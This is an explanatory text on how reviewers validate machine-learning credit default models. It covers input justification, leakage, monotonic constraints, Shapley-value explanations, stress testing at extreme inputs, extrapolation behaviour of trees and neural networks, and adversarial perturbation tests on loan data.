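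In the data that Blattner and Spiess used, roughly 250,000 of about 650,000 credit card applicants had no recorded outcome, mainly because lenders had rejected them. None of the technology companies that built models for the study tried reject inference, and they left those applicants out of the training data. The study's accuracy figures therefore describe people whom some lender had already approved for a card.

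### A reason for every input

A reviewer next asks why each input should be related to repayment. Someone who applies to six lenders in a month may be short of cash, so there is an obvious reason to include a count of recent applications. According to FinRegLab, banks tend to use fewer inputs than other lenders, some of which use thousands in a model. Each extra input needs its own data checks, and a reviewer will not give the reasons for 600 inputs the serious thought they could give to 40.

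Developers can easily invent reasons for a model's behavior after the fact. If a model treats long-held bank accounts as a sign of risk, a developer might explain that these customers stay because other banks won't accept them. Writing down the expected direction of each effect before fitting the model can help prevent this. If an effect then comes out the other way, developers need to investigate it rather than invent another explanation.

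Some inputs are proxies for something the bank can't measure or shouldn't use. A bank that lacks a shop's sales figures might use the industry average instead. In the 2011 guidance, the FDIC and the other agencies asked banks to identify, justify and document such proxies. The current text no longer includes that request, but doing this is still ordinary good practice. Sudjianto and Zhang give the example of a customer's location, which may predict default but add nothing once the model has income and credit history. They suggest testing whether location still predicts default among people with the same income and credit history. The test is also worth running for legal reasons, because location can stand in for race, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits racial discrimination in lending.

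Leakage is a different fault, in which an input contains information that the bank gets only after it has made the loan. Suppose a developer takes each borrower's data from today's customer file, which includes the number of calls from the collections department. Borrowers who defaulted have had many calls and the others almost none. The model will have a very high AUC in testing but be useless for new applicants, none of whom has had a call. An AUC that looks too good is therefore a reason to check for leakage. Developers can prevent leakage by recording the date of each input and discarding anything later than the loan decision. Blattner and Spiess, for example, took their inputs from the half-yearly credit record before each application.

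### Whether the PD moves the right way

Once the inputs are settled, the reviewer checks the shape of the model, beginning with direction. A developer can force the direction with a monotonic constraint. If *f* is the model's PD and *a* is less than *b*, an increasing constraint on one input requires

*f*(*a*, other inputs) ≤ *f*(*b*, other inputs)

for every possible combination of the other inputs. In common boosted-tree software, the program rejects any split that would break the rule and limits the values in later branches so that they can't reverse it.

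The number of late payments in the past year is a good candidate for such a constraint. Suppose that 9 of 60 borrowers with four late payments defaulted (15%), but only 4 of 40 borrowers with five (10%). It is implausible that a fifth late payment makes a borrower safer, and with so few borrowers the difference could easily be due to chance. An unconstrained program may still copy it into the model, whereas a constrained one would in effect pool the two groups and give both a default rate of about 13%. Apart from any gain in accuracy, the bank would not have to explain why another late payment would have improved an applicant's chances.

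Constraining credit utilization is more doubtful. FinRegLab reports that models often predict the lowest risk for people who use a moderate share of their credit limits. People near their limits are riskier, but so are people who hardly borrow at all, about whom the lender knows little. Suppose 1,000 borrowers use none of their credit and 6% of them default, while 4,000 use a moderate share and 3% default. A constraint that the PD may never fall as utilization rises would force the model to assign both groups a PD of about 3.6%, unless another input separates them. The non-users' PD would then be well below their 6% default rate. FinRegLab suggests using a second variable to capture the opposite trend. The time since a person last borrowed might work here.

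Loan amount is a harder case. A larger debt is harder to repay, which is a reason to use an increasing constraint. Yet a bank's records may show default falling as loans get larger, because officers granted large loans only to strong businesses. This is the selection problem again, and an unconstrained program will learn the pattern as if borrowing more lowered the risk of default. The constraint would stop the model from giving an applicant a lower PD for requesting a larger loan. It doesn't determine how steeply the PD should rise, though, since even a flat line satisfies it.

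Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much such constraints reduce accuracy by fitting boosted-tree models to five public datasets with and without them, using three software libraries. Both versions of each model used the same training loans, test loans and range of possible settings. Koklev constrained an input only where economic reasoning and earlier research supported a direction for its effect and the training data were consistent with it. The table gives the average loss in performance across the three libraries, as a percentage of the unconstrained model's score. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the PD and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), so lower is better.

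| Data | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans, US | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, consumer borrowers | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Credit cards, Taiwan | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Company bankruptcies, Poland | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Consumer credit, Germany | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

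On the two largest datasets, the constraints barely reduced performance. The exception was the Polish company data, where a bank that looked only at the AUC would have missed most of the decline. The AUC fell by 2.4%, which would take a score of 0.90 to about 0.88, and many banks would accept that. But the Brier score, which also reflects calibration, was much worse, and a measure focused on how well the model identifies defaulters fell by 14% to 16%.

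Koklev concludes that constraints reduce performance most on smaller datasets with many constrained inputs. The Polish result fits this, but five datasets are too few to separate the effect of size from that of the number of constraints or the kind of borrower. The Polish dataset is also the only one about companies, whose accounting ratios may be best at a certain level rather than always better when higher or always better when lower. Four of the five tests split the same data randomly into training and test sets, so they don't test whether constraints help when the economy changes. The exception was Lending Club, where the training loans were from 2007 to 2015 and the test loans from 2017 and 2018.

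### Partial dependence

If the developer leaves some inputs unconstrained, the reviewer needs a way to see what the finished model does with them. A partial dependence plot shows the average PD as one input changes. For input *j* at value *a*, with *n* borrowers in the data, the height of the curve is

(1/*n*) × the sum, over all borrowers *i*, of *f*(*a*, the other inputs of borrower *i*)

The program sets everyone's utilization to, for example, 90%, leaves their other data unchanged, and averages the resulting PDs. It then repeats this for other utilization values.

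A model with two yes-or-no inputs, high utilization and a recent late payment, might predict a probability of default (PD) of 2% for borrowers with neither, 5% for those with high utilization alone, 6% for those with a late payment alone, and 19% for those with both. Suppose one borrower in five has a recent late payment. If everyone's utilization is set to low, the average PD is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%. If everyone's is set to high, it is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 19% = 7.8%. The partial dependence plot therefore shows a rise of five percentage points, but the rise is three points for borrowers without a late payment and thirteen for those with one. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which draws a separate line for each borrower, would show the two groups.

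Correlated inputs cause a worse problem. Suppose that in the bank's data the borrowers with high utilization, again one in five, are exactly those with a late payment. Model A uses only utilization and gives a PD of 19% when it is high and 2% when it is low. Model B uses only late payments and gives 19% to borrowers who have one and 2% to the rest. The two models give identical PDs to every borrower in the data, but the utilization plot climbs from 2% to 19% for Model A and is flat at 5.4% for Model B. Each plot describes its own model correctly, but neither shows which input matters for default, because no borrower in the data has high utilization without a late payment, or the reverse. To draw the plots, the program had to calculate PDs for made-up borrowers with high utilization and no late payments.

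Real inputs are rarely perfectly correlated, but credit data contain many near-duplicates, such as late payments over 30, 60 and 90 days. A reviewer should therefore check how many real borrowers are near each point of the curve before interpreting it.

### Shapley values

A partial dependence plot describes a model's average behavior. Shapley values explain one prediction, by dividing the difference between an applicant's PD and a reference level among the inputs. The idea comes from game theory, where it is a way to share out what a team has earned. For a model with *p* inputs, the share of input *j* is

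φ*ⱼ* = the sum, over all sets *S* of other inputs, of [|*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*!] × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *v*(*S*) is the average PD when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have values from a reference group. The factorial term is a weight that makes the formula equal to the average change in PD from adding input *j*, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added.

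Two inputs can be added in only two orders. In the first model above, an applicant with both high utilization and a late payment has a PD of 19%, and the reference borrower, who has neither, has a PD of 2%. Utilization raises the PD by three percentage points if it is added first (from 2% to 5%) and by thirteen if it is added second (from 6% to 19%), so its Shapley value is the average, eight points. The late payment adds four points if it is first and fourteen if it is second, for an average of nine. The two values add up to the 17-point difference between the applicant and the reference. Software usually works with the logarithm of the odds instead of the PD, and *SHAP in Practice*, an online textbook chapter, describes attributions that add up to the difference between the applicant's log-odds and the population average.

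How much each input contributes to a prediction depends on whom the applicant is compared with. If the developer compares the same applicant with a borrower who also has high utilization but no late payment, and whose predicted default risk is 5%, the late payment accounts for all 14 percentage points of the difference and utilization for none. FinRegLab notes that many software tools use a random sample of the development data unless the user changes the setting, and that many lenders use approved applicants instead when they have to explain a rejection. A reviewer who finds only a ranked list of inputs in the documentation should ask what the developer compared the applicants with.

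Correlation is a problem here too, and the workarounds have drawbacks. The usual calculation fills in the missing inputs from the reference group as if the inputs were independent. For an applicant with a late payment and high utilization, it attributes Model A's prediction entirely to utilization and Model B's entirely to the late payment, although the two models make the same predictions for everyone in the data. Another version fills in only values that are likely given the inputs already known. For both models, it attributes half the prediction to each input, including the one the model never uses. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, a chapter of the same textbook, warns that when the independence assumption is wrong, the attributions can differ from the effect of actually changing the input. The first version is better for checking what the model computes, but a bank should not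 use either version to tell a customer what causes default.

Near-duplicate inputs can also hide an important factor or crowd out the others. In an example from FinRegLab, the four inputs with the largest values for a rejected applicant are all counts of late card payments, at 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. A list of the top four reasons would therefore repeat the same reason four times. Combining them gives one reason with a value of 0.7, and utilization, unsecured balances and a bankruptcy take the other three places. Some lenders have begun to use Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that divides the contribution first among groups of related inputs and then within each group. Grouping makes the list more stable, but someone still has to choose the groups.

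### Testing the explanation tools

Explanations of a complex model are hard to test because there is no known correct explanation to compare them with. Blattner and Spiess instead tested whether the explanations predicted how the model would behave. They took 3,000 card applicants to whom a boosted-tree model had given a probability of default above 10%, treated them as rejected, and had each tool name the four inputs that contributed most to each rejection. Five technology companies took part in this task, and the researchers added four open-source tools. The models ranged from a logistic regression with 44 inputs to boosted trees and a neural network with 652 inputs.

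In one test, the researchers looked for other applicants with similar values on the four named inputs. If those inputs drove the decision, the model should reject most of these applicants too. In the other test, they improved the four inputs and checked whether the PD fell more than when they changed inputs chosen at random or inputs closely correlated with the named ones.

The tools that passed both tests on both simple and complex models all used Shapley values and picked the inputs that raised the applicant's PD the most. Tools that ignored the sign of the Shapley value, and so could pick inputs that helped the applicant, did well on the simple models but struggled on the complex ones. Tools based on LIME also struggled on the complex models. LIME fits a small linear model to the complex model's predictions for made-up applicants close to the real one, and uses the linear model's weights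 as the explanation. Some tools did no better than a random choice of inputs.

Even with good tools, improving four of the 652 inputs changed the PD only slightly, because the complex models spread their weight over many related inputs. The researchers also used the tools to explain how a model's predictions shifted on applicants from a later period, a task closer to validation. Some tools explained much of the shift, while others again did no better than chance.

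The study is more than three years old, and its models were simpler to build than a bank's. The bureau also hid the names of some inputs, which kept the companies from applying their knowledge of credit. The general finding has held up in practice, though. FinRegLab reports that lenders have increasingly moved to Shapley values, and it describes a version of the second test that a bank can run itself. The bank replaces all the inputs behind one stated reason with those of a real low-risk applicant, recalculates the PD, and checks that the PD falls and that the reason moves down the list. Using a real applicant's values avoids some of the impossible combinations of inputs.

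A tool that passes can still be hard to use. According to *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026), Shapley values and LIME produce numbers that credit staff find difficult to interpret or act on. Blattner and Spiess raise, with medium confidence, the more serious worry that a short list of main drivers may lose information about how the model behaves in unusual cases. A borrower with a very large loan is such a case in most portfolios.

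### Benchmarking against a simpler model

A reviewer should also check whether the model's complexity is justified. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend comparing a model with a simpler one and a more complex one. If the simpler model does about as well, the bank should probably use it. If the more complex one does much better, the bank's model is missing something.

Comparing two models is informative only if they differ in one respect at a time. In tests by Blattner and Spiess, boosted trees had an AUC of 0.871 and logistic regression 0.820, but the trees had 652 inputs and the regression 44. A small neural network with the same 44 inputs scored 0.802, lower than the regression. The researchers tuned the network by hand, so it may not have been the best possible, but the result suggests that much of the gain came from the extra inputs rather than the more flexible form. In a challenge to one bank's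 scoring model for car loans, Rida made a better comparison by also fitting boosted trees to the original 13 variables alone.

Reviewers usually learn more from the loans on which the two models disagree than from the averages. Rida included a swap-set analysis, which examines the applicants whom one model would approve and the other would reject. The bank can see how borrowers performed if the old model approved them and the new one would not. It has no outcomes for applicants whom the old model rejected and the new one would accept, even though lending to them is the new risk it is about to take. A bank can start by making a limited number of these loans and monitoring them closely.

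A benchmark doesn't explain the model, though, even when the two agree closely. Some lenders once fitted a linear model to a machine-learning model's predictions and explained the linear model instead. According to FinRegLab, practitioners now widely recognize that this doesn't accurately measure how much each input matters in the original model.

### Theory, structure or explanation

Reviewers disagree about which of this evidence makes a design sound. The older view, reflected in the 2011 guidance, is that a model should rest on a theory of why borrowers default, with data used only to set the weights. This protects against relying on patterns that held by accident in one period. But credit theory predicts the direction of an effect far better than its size, and it offers little guidance on how variables combine. Theory also shaped the older models less than people remember. FinRegLab gives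 the example of a developer who has four similar measures of card limits and keeps two for a logistic regression on statistical grounds. The developer may not know what distinct risk each one captures, and the file rarely records why the developer dropped the other two.

Sudjianto and Zhang hold that a bank should build a model whose structure people can read, so that nobody needs a separate tool to explain it. They regard partial dependence plots, Shapley values and LIME as approximations that may not describe the model accurately. One readable form builds the score from separate pieces:

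*z* = *g*₀ + the sum of *gⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + the sum of *gⱼₖ*(*xⱼ*, *xₖ*)

Each *gⱼ* is a curve for one input, which can take any shape that machine learning fits, and each *gⱼₖ* is a surface for a pair of inputs. A model with 30 inputs has 30 curves and up to 435 surfaces, of which the developer might keep ten. A credit officer can review the resulting 40 charts in an afternoon and object to the ones that make no sense. In the earlier example, the jump to 19% for high utilization with a late payment would appear on the surface for those two inputs.

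Sudjianto and Zhang also count some neural networks as interpretable, because a network that replaces negative values with zero behaves as an exact linear formula within each small region of inputs. These formulas are of limited help, because there may be thousands of regions, and an applicant with slightly more income can fall under a different formula. FinRegLab similarly notes that models labeled "inherently interpretable" can still involve complex mathematics and need careful testing.

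The argument for using a complex model and explaining it afterwards is that it can predict more accurately. Rida argued in 2019 that boosted trees predicted default much better than a bank's existing model, and that Shapley values made them less of a black box than regulators supposed. Most lenders that FinRegLab describes now combine some limits on model structure with explanation tools. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies allow this combination in their 2026 guidance.

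The argument for complex models is weaker if interpretable ones are nearly as accurate, as they often seem to be in consumer credit. The technology companies in the study by Blattner and Spiess built six models of their own. One used only 20 inputs and a method designed for transparency, and another had monotonic constraints on 187 inputs. The study doesn't disclose which score belongs to which model, but all six had an AUC between 0.844 and 0.871. These two models therefore scored at most 0.027 below the best, which is equivalent to wrongly ranking 27 more pairs of borrowers in every 1,000. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* advises lenders to start with an interpretable model whenever the loss of AUC is small, which its authors think is true for many consumer portfolios.

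A readable model seems the right default when materiality is high, because a reviewer can object to its curves directly, whereas an explanation tool shows only an approximation of the model. Readability does not correct for borrowers missing from the data. If officers granted large loans only to strong businesses, the curve for loan amount will still slope the wrong way. The evidence that readable models give up little predictive performance also comes almost entirely from consumer lending. The one set of company data in Koklev's comparison showed by far the largest drop, so a bank with large business loans should measure the drop on its own portfolio and should not rely on the AUC alone.

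## Testing a model at extreme input values

A credit model returns a probability of default (PD) even for a loan far larger than any in its data. A reviewer therefore has to test the model on unusual inputs to find where its estimates stop being reliable.

"Stress test" has two meanings in banking, and people often confuse both with sensitivity analysis. In a model stress test, a reviewer sets a model's inputs to extreme values, whereas sensitivity analysis changes them only slightly. Banks now do both as professional practice. A scenario stress test uses models to estimate a bank's losses in an assumed recession or other shock, so it tests the bank rather than the models.

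A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Suppose a boosted-tree model gives a PD of 2% for a $550,000 loan. The PD stays at 2% when the reviewer raises the amount by 1%, which suggests the model is stable. But it also stays at 2% when the reviewer raises the amount to $5 million, which is alarming. A recession scenario would probably miss this problem, because the bank would run it on the loans it already holds.

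### Small changes to ordinary borrowers

Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, show how a bank can put a number on sensitivity. The authors work in model risk management at Wells Fargo. They make 100 slightly altered copies of each borrower by adding random noise to the inputs, and run the model on every copy. A borrower's volatility is

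√[(1/100) × the sum, over the 100 copies, of (new prediction − original prediction)²]

and the model's score is the average over all borrowers. The score has no natural pass mark, so it is mainly useful for comparing models.

One study compared a regression, boosted trees and a neural network on the Taiwanese credit card data. With noise equal to 5% of each numeric input's standard deviation, the trees were 23% more volatile than the regression and the network was 18% more volatile. When the noise also covered sex, education and marital status, the network became the most volatile because it relied on those inputs most. A US lender could not use sex or marital status. The trees still ranked borrowers with altered inputs better than the other two models did, and the study favored the trees overall.

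A reviewer learns more by finding the source of the volatility. For the trees, one main source was the latest bill amount, where the PD rose and fell repeatedly over short distances. There is no economic reason for a slightly larger bill to raise the risk, then lower it, then raise it again, and Prakash R and colleagues suggest that a monotonic constraint might help. Elsewhere, a PD may move sharply because actual default risk rises sharply. The authors admit that this is difficult to distinguish from instability, so they compare the volatile regions with the model's partial dependence plot.

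The result depends on how the reviewer adds noise. Volatility was 12% to 17% higher when the researchers moved highly correlated inputs, such as successive monthly bills, together rather than independently, because independent changes partly cancel out. The researchers also tried adding more noise in ranges with few borrowers, since a $1,000 change is large for someone who owes $5,000 but trivial for someone who owes $400,000.

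This method resets any altered value outside the observed range to the observed minimum or maximum. That is sensible for testing stability among ordinary borrowers, but the test doesn't show how the model handles loans larger than those in the bank's data.

### Pushing the model past its data

A hypothetical business-loan model was fitted to 20,000 loans of $10,000 to $600,000. Only 50 of the loans were above $500,000, and one of those defaulted.

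The reviewer first records the range of each input in the development data and the number of loans and defaults near each end. The maximum alone can mislead, because a single loan of $10 million would have extended the observed range to that amount even with no other loans close to it. In this example, the reviewer would mark both $500,000, where the data become sparse, and $600,000, where they end, as edges for loan amount.

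Next, the reviewer takes a few hundred real borrowers and changes one input at a time. For loan amount, the values might be $10,000, $100,000, $500,000, $600,000, $1 million, $2 million and $5 million. The last value should be the largest request the bank could plausibly receive and approve. If the model also uses the ratio of the loan to the firm's revenue, the reviewer has to recalculate it for each amount, or the inputs will describe a borrower who can't exist. Plotting the PDs gives one curve per borrower, as in the ICE plots used to review a model's design. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) recommends marking each case's actual value on its curve to show how much of the curve is extrapolation.

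The reviewer then changes several inputs together. Ten inputs at a low, middle and high value give 59,049 combinations, which a computer can run quickly. Thirty inputs give more than 200 trillion, so the reviewer might instead test every pair of inputs, which takes 3,915 runs per borrower. The reviewer might also add some larger combinations that credit officers consider dangerous.

Some of these combinations are impossible, such as a firm with two years of trading and five years of late payments. The reviewer should discard those and keep the ones that are possible but absent from the data. For example, a $5 million loan to a firm with $1 million in revenue may be absent because no loan officer ever approved one, but a firm could still apply for one. The method of Prakash R and colleagues, by contrast, allows only combinations of categories already present in the training data.

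In the results, the reviewer looks for three kinds of behavior:

- A jump is a large change in PD over a short distance, for instance from 5% to 9% as credit utilization goes from 80% to 81%.
- A reversal is a PD that falls where risk should rise.
- A flat stretch is a range over which the PD doesn't respond at all.

None of these findings is necessarily a fault. The PD may reasonably level off for firms that have traded for more than 15 years, since a sixteenth year adds little. The reviewer has to compare each finding with actual default rates where there are enough loans, and with credit officers' judgment where there are too few.

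### What each kind of model does beyond its data

Suppose the last split on loan amount in a decision tree is at $500,000. The 50 larger loans form the final group, or leaf, and one of them defaulted, so the leaf's PD is 2%. A $5 million loan falls into the same leaf and also gets 2%. In a boosted model, which sums many trees, every tree's output is constant above the highest split on loan amount in any of the trees, so the sum is constant too. Random forests, which average many trees, behave similarly. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) explains that a forest's estimate beyond the data stays close to the value of the nearest training samples.

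Logistic regression continues its slope in log-odds, which is the score *z* from which it calculates the PD. A PD of 2% corresponds to log-odds of −3.89. If the log-odds rise by 0.5 for each unit of the natural logarithm of the loan amount, then at $5 million

*z* = −3.89 + 0.5 × ln(5,000,000 / 500,000) = −3.89 + 1.15 = −2.74

and the PD is 1 / (1 + e^2.74), or about 6.1%. That is three times the tree's estimate for the same loan.

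It is tempting to conclude that the tree is wrong and the true PD is 6.1%, but the slope is itself an assumption. Suppose another developer had used the loan amount in dollars instead of its logarithm, and found that the log-odds rise by 0.1 per $100,000. At $500,000 the two regressions have the same PD and the same slope. Between $300,000 and $500,000 their PDs differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, so no realistic number of loans in that range would show which is right. Beyond the data they separate:

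| Loan amount | Tree | Regression on log of amount | Regression on dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| $1 million | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| $2 million | 2.0% | 3.9% | 8.4% |
| $5 million | 2.0% | 6.1% | 65% |

The true PD at $5 million could be any of these or none. It could even be 1%, if firms that borrow that much have audited accounts and plenty of collateral to lose. The test shows that the bank doesn't know the PD of a $5 million loan, which it can learn only from evidence about loans of that size.

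Neural networks usually resemble one of the regressions. A ReLU network, the common kind that replaces negative values with zero, is linear within each of a finite number of regions, so its score must eventually follow a straight line in any direction. To test how soon this happens, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The fits had an R² above 0.99 (1 would be exact), so the networks became linear almost immediately beyond the training data.

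Xu and colleagues also proved that, along any ray from the origin, the slope of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a constant, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. If a developer has rescaled the inputs so that the average borrower is at zero, a ray is a straight line outward from that borrower. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained on squared error, which is not how banks usually fit PD models, but they found the same pattern in experiments with networks of various widths and depths. A network that receives the loan amount in dollars might therefore behave like the last column of the table, and one that receives its logarithm like the second-to-last column. If large loans looked safer in the data because officers chose those borrowers carefully, the log-odds could also fall as the loan amount rises. A fall of 0.02 per $100,000 would take the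 PD from 2% to 0.8% at $5 million.

A PD model whose score keeps rising or falling linearly as an input grows will eventually predict a PD near 0% or 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved more generally, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, that in almost every direction a ReLU network's confidence in one of its answers approaches 100% as the input moves away from the training data. A bank therefore can't rely on the model's confidence to identify unusual applications. Hein and colleagues showed that a radial basis function network instead assigns nearly equal probabilities to the possible answers. For a model with two outcomes, that means a PD of about 50%, which isn't a sensible fallback estimate for a business loan either.

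These theorems cover ReLU and similar activation functions, but many modern networks use smoother ones. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* that the results don't automatically carry over to those networks. They tested a network built from GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and found that its error grew on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

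The tree's mistake may be the more dangerous one in practice, because a PD of 2% looks ordinary, whereas a credit officer who sees a PD of 65% for an established company will ask what went wrong.

Some boosted-tree software fits a small linear model inside each leaf, so a model labeled "boosted trees" can still continue a slope past the data. Sudjianto and Zhang describe this variant as easier to interpret, and *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) discusses it as a way around the limits of constant leaves. For similar reasons, Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, combined a forest with a regression and found that the combination could predict well outside the training data. Its success there depends on the regression having the right form, the same assumption about the slope as before.

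Collecting more loans of the usual size is unlikely to improve a model's predictions for much larger loans. *TabularMath* (2026) tested models on tables of numbers whose correct answers a program had computed. When TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for such tables, received 2,048 rows instead of 128, its accuracy rose by 22.5 percentage points on cases within the range of those rows. On cases outside that range, it rose by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. These were arithmetic problems with exact answers, so the sizes of these gains don't transfer to credit.

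### Ordinary values in extraordinary combinations

An application can be far from the data even if every input is within its observed range. Suppose loan amount and revenue, both on a log scale, have a correlation of 0.8. One firm is two standard deviations above average on both. Another is two above average on loan amount and two below on revenue. Checking each input separately would rate the two firms as equally unusual. The Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlation into account, is 2.1 for the first firm and 6.3 for the second.

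Even a stricter definition of the data's boundary can include areas with no data. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) cites a common definition of extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training data. With two inputs, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. A program can quickly check whether a case is inside the hull, but the hull can contain large empty areas, especially when inputs are correlated. If a bank has made thousands of loans below $500,000 and a handful at $10 million, a $4 million loan may be well inside the hull even though the training data contains no similar loan.

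Combinations of inputs missing from the training data also affect what a network learns. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolated a linear relation correctly if the training data extended in every direction from the origin, and often failed if some directions were absent. Credit data nearly always lack some directions, because lenders turn down the applicants who would have supplied that data. If all the large loans in the training data went to borrowers with large revenues, the network has little basis for separating the effect of loan size from that of revenue.

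Searching for bad combinations of inputs can be more efficient than listing them. *PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020), from the Royal Bank of Canada and its research institute Borealis AI, starts from a real applicant and makes many variants by replacing some inputs with values taken from other applicants. The program favors variants that move the model's output toward a different decision with few and small changes, mixes them with one another, and repeats until the decision flips. A reviewer can then judge whether it makes sense for those changes to flip the decision. Each value is realistic alone because it comes from the data, but the combination may not be, so the method includes a later step to deal with that. Because it uses only recorded values, the method never tests a loan larger than the largest on record.

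### Capped and missing inputs

Many banks alter inputs before they reach the model. Sudjianto and Zhang list capping, which replaces values above a limit with the limit, among the usual treatments for outliers. If the bank's system caps loan amount at $500,000, both regressions in the table give 2% for a $5 million loan, the same as the tree. The reviewer therefore has to test the whole process from application form to PD. A test of the formula alone would show PD rising at loan amounts above the cap, which the formula never receives in actual use.

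Capping inputs can be a reasonable precaution. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) limits its inputs to the training range because the test period included a day of unusually heavy traffic. Capping doesn't change the output of ordinary trees, which already treat all values beyond the last split alike. In a regression or a neural network, it prevents absurd PDs like the 65% above, but the PD then stops responding to the input beyond the cap, which is harder to notice. The bank should keep the original value as well as the capped one. Otherwise its monitoring reports will show a growing number of loans at exactly $500,000 and not their actual sizes.

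Missing values need their own test. A developer may fill a gap with the average or treat "missing" as a category. Suppose the average firm in the data has revenue of $600,000. If a firm asks for $5 million and leaves its revenue blank, filling in the average makes the model score it as a firm asking for about eight times its annual revenue. Treating "missing" as a category can understate the risk of a large loan. On small loans, a blank may only mean that the owner keeps no formal accounts, and such borrowers may default no more often than others. A blank is much more worrying on a $5 million application, but the model has learned only from small loans. The reviewer should blank out each input in turn, at several loan sizes, and check the resulting PD. The reviewer should also look for codes such as −999, which a regression will treat as real amounts if the system passes them through.

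### Measuring how far an application is from the data

The bank can also check each new application against the loans in the development data. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend several tools for finding outliers in those data, and the same tools work on new cases. An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate one case from all the others; unusual cases need few. The local outlier factor compares the density of the data around a case with the density around its neighbors.

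Ecologists who map species and soils have the same difficulty when they predict for places where nobody has taken samples. Meyer and Pebesma's *Predicting into unknown space* (2020) proposes a dissimilarity index for this purpose:

index = distance from the new case to the nearest training case / average distance between training cases

The method rescales and weights the inputs, then measures distance across all of them. According to *waywiser* (2023), a software package that implements the method, the limit comes from the interquartile-range rule that developers use to flag outliers. If the middle half of the training cases' index values runs from 0.2 to 0.5, a case with an index value above 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.95 is outside the model's area of applicability.

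A bank that borrows this method should watch for two problems. First, because only the nearest training case counts, a single $5 million loan in the data would make the next one look familiar. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) addresses this by also counting the training cases within the limit. Second, developers often weight inputs by their importance in the model, and loan amount may rank low because the data contain few large loans. The check would then give little weight to the input that makes the application unusual.

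There is some evidence that distance predicts error. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) grouped predictions by their dissimilarity from the training data and found that errors grew as dissimilarity increased. In 16 of 20 comparisons, a cutoff perfectly separated the reliable groups from the unreliable ones, though the data came from outside lending. Rocha and colleagues offer a counterexample from a mathematical curve. A model that had recovered the exact formula could answer 56.3% of the questions far from the training data with certainty, while distance measures rated those same questions the most doubtful. Groups of neural networks also gave confident wrong answers to them, so agreement among similar models is weak evidence that a prediction is right. Credit has no exact formula to recover, so distance is a better warning there than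 in the counterexample. It still shows only that the data offer little support for the PD, not whether the PD is too high or too low.

### Writing down the reliable range

The stress test should end in a written range within which the bank may rely on the model. For the invented business-loan model, it might look like this:

| Input | Development data | Result of the test | Documented range |
|---|---|---|---|
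| Loan amount | $10,000 to $600,000, with 50 loans above $500,000 | PD flat above $500,000 | $10,000 to $500,000 |
| Loan as a share of annual revenue | 1% to 80%, few above 50% | PD falls from 9% to 6% between 60% and 80% | Up to 50% |
| Years in business | 1 to 60 | PD levels off after 15 years, as expected | 1 year or more |
| Revenue missing | 3% of loans, all below $100,000 | Same PD at every loan amount | Loans below $100,000 only |

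The last row is a joint limit, and most models need a few of these. Choosing $500,000 over $600,000 is a judgment, because one default among 50 loans is too little data to support a PD estimate. Another reviewer might choose $400,000. The document should explain the choice so that the bank can revise the limit when it has data on more loans.

A range is useful only if the bank's systems check applications against it and someone decides how to handle those that fall outside it. The 2026 guidance has no such table, but the Federal Reserve and the other agencies write that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk. When a bank extends a model to a new use, they regard it as sound practice to consider further analysis of that use and to review the existing controls. A bank that built its model for loans up to $500,000 and now wants to use it for a $5 million loan is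 arguably extending it to a new use, and a written range makes that much harder to do unnoticed.

### Experiments with altered loan applications

Researchers have tested how credit models respond to altered inputs, mostly with dishonest applicants in mind. An early study, *Robust Classification of Financial Risk* (2018), found that changes averaging 1.3% per input caused a model that predicted loan grades to misclassify 95% of cases.

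Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, ran more realistic tests on Lending Club loans that changed only inputs an applicant could alter. They fitted a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (the type of network behind language models) adapted to tables. One test set some of these inputs to their minimum or maximum at random. Another, called DeepFool, searched for the smallest change that would make a model classify a future defaulter as someone who would repay.

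| Model | AUC, original data | AUC after random flips | Defaulters identified, original data | Defaulters identified after DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.861 | 75.8% | 56.2% |
| Neural network | 0.901 | 0.855 | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| Transformer | 0.905 | 0.864 | 75.9% | 50.5% |

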